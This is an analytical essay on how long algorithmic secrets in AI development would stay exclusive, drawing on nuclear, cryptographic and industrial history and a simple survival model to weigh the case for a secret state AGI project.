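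Soviet archives indicate that Soviet scientists took the final step to the two-stage design independently, although just after strong public hints. On 17 February 1954, the chairman of the US Congress's atomic energy committee described the immense power of the 1952 test. Two weeks later, an American test injured the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and caused worldwide alarm. The scientists had just run out of promising alternatives, and within about two months they had the design. They learned from the news that the Americans had a much more powerful bomb, but not how it worked.

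The test followed about 20 months later. Soviet factories already made lithium-6 deuteride, a solid fusion fuel, for the layer cake, so the fuel was less of an obstacle than plutonium had been. The Soviet Union was about three years behind the US in both the idea and the first test, which suggests that most of the delay came from the idea. But the American device of 1952 weighed at least 65 tons and was useless as a weapon. The Soviet Union dropped its 1955 bomb from an aircraft, which the US did not do with a hydrogen bomb until 1956, so the American lead in weapons that an air force could use had almost disappeared.

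### How fast secrets reached rival companies

In 1985, the economist Edwin Mansfield published what he described as the first systematic evidence on how quickly technological information leaks between companies. In his data from 100 American firms, rivals generally learned of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and of the detailed nature and workings of a new product or process within about a year.

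These figures are much shorter than the cryptographic lags and closer to the recent AI ones. Companies can leak information through customers, suppliers and staff who change jobs, while GCHQ could forbid its mathematicians to tell even their families about their work. But Mansfield measured when rivals had the information, not when they could use it, and averages across ordinary firms may not apply to a project with military security.

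Using the information can take considerably longer. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* uses citations to measure how ideas spread between firms, and finds a typical lag of 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. Citations appear only after the later researchers have published their own work, so these lags overstate how long it takes to learn of an idea.

### Secrets that nobody has disclosed

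The cryptographic cases are a biased sample of government secrets. Ellis explains that agencies normally allow disclosure only once secrecy can bring no further benefit. Secrets that are still useful are therefore missing from the record, so the known lifetimes are too short on average.

Suppose an agency makes three discoveries in the same year, and they stay exclusive for 2, 10 and 40 years. A historian writing 25 years later can know about only the first two and would calculate an average of 6 years, when the true average is more than 17.

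Cryptography offers hints of such missing cases. After Coppersmith's disclosure, Shamir challenged him to say that he had found no stronger attack on DES since, and *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* records that Coppersmith chose not to answer. His silence doesn't show whether he had found one, since someone bound by secrecy might refuse to answer either way. Schneier noted in 1998 that no outsider knew whether the NSA had found public-key cryptography before hearing of it from the British. Bobby Inman, a former NSA director, has claimed that it did, according to Times Higher Education. If he is right, the secret lasted longer than the GCHQ dates suggest.

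The known cases are probably also biased in the other direction, because historians write about important discoveries that stayed secret for years and have little reason to record a useful trick that a rival found three weeks later. The record may therefore leave out both the longest-lived secrets and the shortest.

A better reason to expect AI secrets to have shorter lives is that AI developers now employ far more people than worked on cryptography outside government in the early 1970s. Cocks remembers that very few outsiders had a professional interest in the subject then, yet a handful of academics at two American universities matched his discovery about three years after GCHQ made it. What outsiders were looking for also mattered. Many researchers attacked DES between 1977 and 1990, but differential cryptanalysis stayed out of the open literature for most of that time. Today's AI developers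 are all searching for better ways to train the same kind of model, so they would be looking much more directly for a state project's training methods than outsiders were for Ellis's idea.

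## From measured lags to the useful life of a secret

If a state project discovered a better training method, the measured lags suggest that it would have the method to itself for some months, and perhaps longer if it released nothing. It would need a steady supply of new secrets to stay ahead. Supporters and critics of a secret project disagree mostly about how fast secrets leak now and how fast rivals would find them on their own. A simple model shows why those two rates matter.

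### The case for state secrecy

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at every kind of mental work. The commission mainly wanted the US to develop it before China. *AI 2027*, a scenario that forecasters published in April 2025 with a forecast of AI companies' security, adds a concern about theft. In the scenario, China steals the leading American company's best model in early 2027 because the company can't keep out a determined state.

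Advocates of state secrecy had made a more specific case for protecting algorithms earlier in 2024. They assumed that better methods were cutting the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 3.2 (half an order of magnitude) each year. At that rate, two years of methods that nobody else had would be worth a cluster ten times as large, and four years would be worth one a hundred times as large. They guessed that export controls had made compute perhaps three times as expensive for Chinese developers, a disadvantage that leaking a single year of algorithmic progress would cancel out.

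They also thought algorithms needed protection years before model weights did. A rival gains little from stealing an old model, but developers would work out the methods behind an AGI well before they built one.

Advocates of a state project argued that even a short idea can be guarded. They pointed to quantitative trading firms, which manage it even though an employee could reportedly give away a firm's whole edge in an hour. Strict security might slow each AI company by 10%, which no company would accept alone, but they argued that the country would be better off advancing at 90% of its old speed and keeping the results than advancing at full speed and losing everything to China immediately. They thought that only a government could vet staff thoroughly enough, threaten leakers with prison and guard the buildings.

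The lead was meant to give time to make very capable AI safe before a rival had it. One or two years would leave room for that, while one or two months would force both sides to rush. For comparison, 机器之心 reports that Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it would delay pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on alignment and the security of its weights. One such delay would use up most of a two-month lead.

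The advocates expected American developers to be years ahead by default if they kept their secrets. Two and a half years later, the best Chinese models are about six months behind on broad capability. But the forecast assumed much better security, and the US has not set up the kind of project the advocates wanted. The lag alone can't show whether leaks closed the gap, as advocates can argue, or rivals found the methods themselves, as critics can.

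### The case against

Buck and Anders doubt there is much to protect. They name only three algorithmic secrets that would have mattered for safety research: the Chinchilla scaling laws, reinforcement learning on chains of thought, and OpenAI's early knowledge that scaling up reinforcement learning for agents would not be enough for massive gains. They suspect companies hold fewer such secrets now. Their list includes only secrets that are now public, partly because an outsider can't name one that a company still holds.

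The third example is a negative result, which may be the easiest kind of secret to keep. A finished product doesn't show which approaches its developer tried and abandoned, so a rival may have to repeat the failures.

Much of the past progress came from published ideas. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which draws on work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, highlights the transformer, which replaced an older network design in 2017–2018, and the 2022 correction of the scaling laws. Google published the transformer, and DeepMind published the correction.

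Rivals also search for the same ideas in parallel. OpenAI and Google announced olympiad gold medals within two days of each other. About two weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 equalled it on some cyber tests. On this view, strict secrecy would burden the project's researchers every day but extend its lead by only a few months, because rivals would find the same ideas themselves.

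Still, Anthropic's behaviour suggests that it has some secrets worth keeping. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates from Anthropic's chart that capability rose from about 153 with Claude Opus 4.6 to about 161 with Mythos Preview. A gain of that size used to take around six months, but this one took two, which put Mythos Preview about four months ahead of the old trend. Anthropic attributed the gain to human research and withheld the details. A larger training run may explain part of the jump, so four months probably overstates the research's contribution.

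### How long one secret lasts

Suppose that rediscovery, leaks and supersession each have a constant chance of ending a secret in any month, independently of the others, at rates r, l and s. The chance that the secret survives for t months is then

e^(−(r + l + s)t)

and its expected life is

1 / (r + l + s).

For illustration, suppose that rediscovery alone would take 12 months on average, a leak 24 and supersession 18. The expected life is

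1 / (1/12 + 1/24 + 1/18) ≈ 5.5 months.

Half of such secrets would last less than four months, and about 11% would last a year. Perfect security would remove the leaks and raise the expected life to 7.2 months, and 19% would then last a year.

With these invented averages, an extremely expensive security programme gains only an extra 1.7 months, which is a poor return. The result would be very different if secrets leak as often as the advocates believe.

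| Rediscovery | Supersession | Leak | Expected life | Expected life without leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 18 months | 24 months | 5.5 months | 7.2 months |
| 12 months | 18 months | 3 months | 2.1 months | 7.2 months |
| 36 months | 36 months | 24 months | 10.3 months | 18 months |
| 36 months | 36 months | 3 months | 2.6 months | 18 months |

If a leak takes only three months on average, perfect security more than triples the secret's life. If rivals would also need three years to find or surpass the method, perfect security multiplies the secret's life by seven. People who accept the same model could therefore disagree about whether to build a secret project because they estimate these times differently.

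Imperfect security still helps. With the 12- and 18-month averages, lengthening the average time to a leak from three months to 12 raises the secret's expected life from 2.1 months to 4.5. That gain is nearly half of what perfect security would add. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that frontier developers can probably start implementing the third of their five security levels now, while still working more or less like ordinary companies. If that level made leaks several times rarer, developers could get much of the benefit without a state project. But nobody has measured how the levels affect the leak rate.

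### What the constant rates hide

A constant rate of rediscovery is a doubtful assumption. Reinforcement learning on long chains of thought may have needed a strong base model to work well, so rivals with weaker models might have had almost no chance of finding it at first. Suppose nobody can rediscover a method for the first six months, and the mean time to rediscovery after that is 12 months, as before. If the other two risks to the secret still apply from the start, with mean times of 24 and 18 months, its expected life rises from 5.5 months to 7.6.

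The single rediscovery rate also combines all rivals. If four rivals search independently and each needs 48 months on average, the first rediscovery comes after 12 months on average. But developers read the same papers, recruit from the same pool of researchers and get new chips at about the same time, so their chances of rediscovery rise and fall together. In the extreme case, all four search identically, and the first rediscovery takes 48 months on average. This raises the secret's expected life to 8.5 months, but a rediscovery then gives all four the method at once. The appearance of four rivals to GPT-4 within three weeks in early 2024 looks more like the result of a shared delay than of independent searches.

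A state project could also change how many developers are searching for the same methods. Absorbing the leading American developers would remove the rivals most likely to rediscover its methods. If they stayed outside the project, one of them might find the same method and publish it, which would reveal it to everyone even if no foreign developer had been close to finding it.

Secrets also differ in how hard they are to rediscover. Suppose half would take rivals four months each on average and the other half 36 months, with leaks and supersession as in the first example. The average life is still about 5.4 months. But 79% of the secrets that survive for six months are the harder kind, and a survivor lasts nearly seven more months on average. A project should therefore become more confident that a secret will last as the secret ages. If all secrets faced the same constant rates, age would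 make no difference.

The project might also not notice when a secret ends, because a rival that discovers the same method has good reason to keep quiet about it. The project could then go on paying for secrecy and relying on its lead after both had become worthless.

### Staying ahead takes a flow of secrets

The number of secrets a project holds at any time equals the rate at which it finds them multiplied by how long they last. For example, a project that finds two a month, each lasting six months on average, holds about 12. If it stops finding new ones, its lead disappears as the old ones expire.

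The same reasoning gives the size of the lead. Suppose a project's algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor g each year, and every gain stays secret for T months. The project then always has the last T months of progress to itself. This is equivalent to multiplying its compute by

g^(T/12).

| All gains stay secret for | Algorithms improve threefold a year | Algorithms improve sixfold a year |
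|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 1.7 times | 2.3 times |
| 7 months | 1.9 times | 2.8 times |
| 14 months | 3.6 times | 8.1 times |
| 24 months | 9 times | 36 times |

Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months on Epoch AI's index up to late 2025, and a Chinese developer took 14 months to match GPT-4 under the looser rule. At the threefold rate, a seven-month lead is worth less than a doubling of compute, so a rival could offset it by buying more chips. The advantage of 10 to 100 times that advocates describe requires secrets that last for years, or much faster progress.

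The formula can also be used to express the value of security in compute. In the first example, stopping every leak lengthened a secret's average life by 1.7 months, which is worth 16% more compute at the threefold rate and 28% more at the sixfold rate. If secrets had been leaking after three months on average, stopping the leaks would be worth 59% and 114% more compute at the same two rates.

These figures are too high to the extent that progress is public, because everyone benefits from a published method. If open work accounted for half of a sixfold annual improvement (in multiplicative terms), a project that kept the rest secret for 14 months would have a 2.8-fold advantage instead of an 8.1-fold one.

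Progress is also less even than the formula implies. If most of it comes from a few large changes, a project that finds one could have a large advantage for a year and almost none for the following two years.

### How fast algorithms improve

The threefold rate is based on language models tested between 2012 and 2023. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of 2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8 a year. MIRI notes that this research focused on pre-training. Epoch AI gets the sixfold rate by combining the trend in frontier models' scores with their training compute. Because those scores come from finished models, the estimate should also include gains from post-training. In the paper behind it, Epoch AI describes its estimates as higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

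The formula needs the rate at which the leader improves, so MIRI's own rates of 16 to 60 times a year aren't suitable. They measure how fast compute requirements fall for followers trying to reach a level that somebody has already reached. One commenter on MIRI's analysis also objected that most of the result depends on two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods.

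Even the sixfold rate may be too low for 2026, if Kaplan is right that algorithms have dominated recent progress. According to 机器之心, he also thinks a developer could possibly remain at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in a single training run. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, also credits algorithms for much of the recent improvement. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, although it can't see their figures. Neither report gives an annual rate that could replace the 3 or the 6 in the formula.

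If Anthropic is right, a leak would do more damage than the older rates imply, because a rival with few chips could use what it learned. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the forum user backslashN (2026) worried that training frontier models with little compute would undermine agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters. One commenter argued that covert projects would be easier than people had assumed. Another pointed out that Anthropic had said only that "most" of its 2026 models were below 10²⁶ operations, so the strongest ones may have used more.

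Some methods would be of little use to a rival without large clusters. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a network design that makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. A rival limited to small runs would gain almost nothing from stealing such a method, and would be unlikely to rediscover it because it would look barely worth using in small experiments. Methods like this should stay exclusive for longer, at least against developers that are short of chips.

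Some of what looks like algorithmic progress may come from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with combinations of public recipes and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, while better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. They used at most 10¹⁹ operations per run, so they could have missed gains that appear only at large scale. They also used only public material, so their results don't show how much of companies' private progress comes from each source. But if private progress follows a similar pattern, a project would have to guard its ways of producing and filtering data as carefully as its network designs, although a large dataset is harder to pass on in conversation than a formula.

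### Why a measured lag is not a secret's life

Lags between public releases can understate how long a secret lasts, because the leader usually has the method well before it releases anything. OpenAI had GPT-4 for seven months before release and probably worked on o1's method for about ten. According to figures 机器之心 reports, Anthropic still had a stronger model internally than in public in November 2026. Its best internal model scored 186.3 on the company's index, 6.9 points above its best public model, Fable 5.2. That gap is wider than the 4.7 points between Fable 5 (June) and Fable 5.1 (August).

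A state project that released nothing would also give rivals no product to study or distill, so its secrets could last even longer. However, late starts and chip shortages lengthen measured lags for reasons other than secrecy.

But a shortage of chips can genuinely lengthen a secret's life too, because it slows the experiments that lead to rediscovery. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

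labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

With the same researchers but a tenth of the compute for research and experiments, a rival would progress at 0.1^0.45 ≈ 35% of the speed. It would take 34 months to make a discovery that takes a well-equipped rival 12 months. The extra 22 months count as part of the secret's life, because the rival with less compute could skip the search if the leader published the method.

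The corrections can easily be as large as the lag, and outsiders rarely know either one. Suppose a rival matches a result seven months after its release. If the leader had the method for five months before release, and the rival understood it three months before releasing its own model, the secret lasted nine months. If the leader had it for only two months before release, and the rival understood it six months before releasing its own model, the secret lasted three months.

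For a well-equipped rival, the lags between American companies are probably the better starting point, since chip shortages distort them less. The closest American rivals took two to three months to match o1 and o3. But they could hire each other's staff and use each other's products, which a state project would try to prevent.

### The cost to the project's own research

Security has to restrict researchers' daily work more to protect ideas than to protect model weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore expect a sharper conflict between security and productivity when protecting ideas, and say an organisation might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its ideas. A developer could then guard its models closely while leaving its researchers fairly free to talk to each other.

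If strict separation between teams slows the project's research by 10%, the figure the advocates use as an illustration, the project loses 1.2 months of progress each year relative to rivals that keep their old pace.

| Average time to a leak before the new rules | Months of lead gained by stopping leaks | Time until a 10% slowdown cancels the gain | Time until a 25% slowdown cancels it |
|---|---|---|---|
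| 24 months | 1.7 | 17 months | 7 months |
| 3 months | 5.1 | 4 years 3 months | 20 months |

Secrecy would leave the project worse off within a year or two if leaks are rare, but it could benefit the project for several years if they are common, which might be all the project needs.

The calculation probably understates the benefit of secrecy in assuming that rivals keep their old pace, since rivals that depended on leaks would slow down as well. The project could also make up some of its losses by reading what others publish. But researchers who dislike the rules might leave, or never join, and take their skills to a competitor. There is no good estimate of the slowdown itself, though the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme suggests that it can be serious.

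### When AI does much of the research

If research speeds up, each month of a lead represents more progress. The best score on Epoch AI's index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. A seven-month lag in 2026 therefore covers nearly twice as much progress as one in 2023.

AI may now be causing another acceleration. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The pace estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when it includes other developers' models. METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further (Mowshowitz,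 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

If the pace really has doubled, AI must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in steps:

1. Capability depends on training compute as well as on algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve roughly two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
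2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress depends on the square root of labour, so labour must increase by the square of two to three, or four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Allowing for this, Cotra guesses that the required increase is now about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report that internal models speed up their work about 12 times, which is close to Cotra's figure. Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration lower, at less than half, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments, and that compute explains part of the acceleration. If Tadepalli is right, a state project would need far more chips to benefit fully from automated researchers.

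What this does to a secret depends on who has the automated researchers. Suppose the pace doubles for everyone. An annual improvement of g becomes g², but rivals also rediscover and surpass each method in half the time. If secrets last half as long overall, the advantage is

(g²)^((T/2)/12) = g^(T/12),

exactly as before. Leaks may not speed up in the same way, because they depend on careless talk, theft and departing staff. With rediscovery and supersession times cut to 6 and 9 months and a leak still taking 24, the expected life is 3.1 months, or 3.6 without leaks. Preventing leaks would then be worth 15% more compute at the doubled sixfold pace, compared with 28% before, because rivals would usually find the method before it leaked.

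The result is different if the leader automates its research first. Suppose a rival is six months behind, and reaching a certain level of AI doubles the pace of research. If the leader reaches that level today, it will have made what used to be a year's progress by the time the rival gets there in six months. Both then advance at the doubled pace, still six months apart, but the gap in algorithms is twice as large as before. At the old rate of sixfold a year, the gap has grown from the equivalent of 2.4 times as much compute to 6 times. If research keeps accelerating as AI improves, the gap will keep growing even though the lag stays at six months.

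A small early lead could therefore be worth more than the earlier calculations suggest, provided the leader keeps its best AI to itself. Buck and Anders expect the leading company to become more secretive in such a period, with fewer releases and less gossip. They think being two months behind could then make much of an outsider's research irrelevant.

Automated research would also change what most needs guarding. A rival that stole the weights of an automated researcher, and had the chips to run it, could find many training methods for itself instead of stealing them one at a time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that weights can reveal some of the algorithms used to make them. A project that protected its ideas might still lose most of its lead if its best model were stolen.

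Faster research would also mean that a project that prepared its security late made more discoveries without full protection. If the project needed two years to arrange the buildings and vetting for the highest security level, and research ran at twice its old pace, the project would make four years' worth of discoveries before the full protection was ready.
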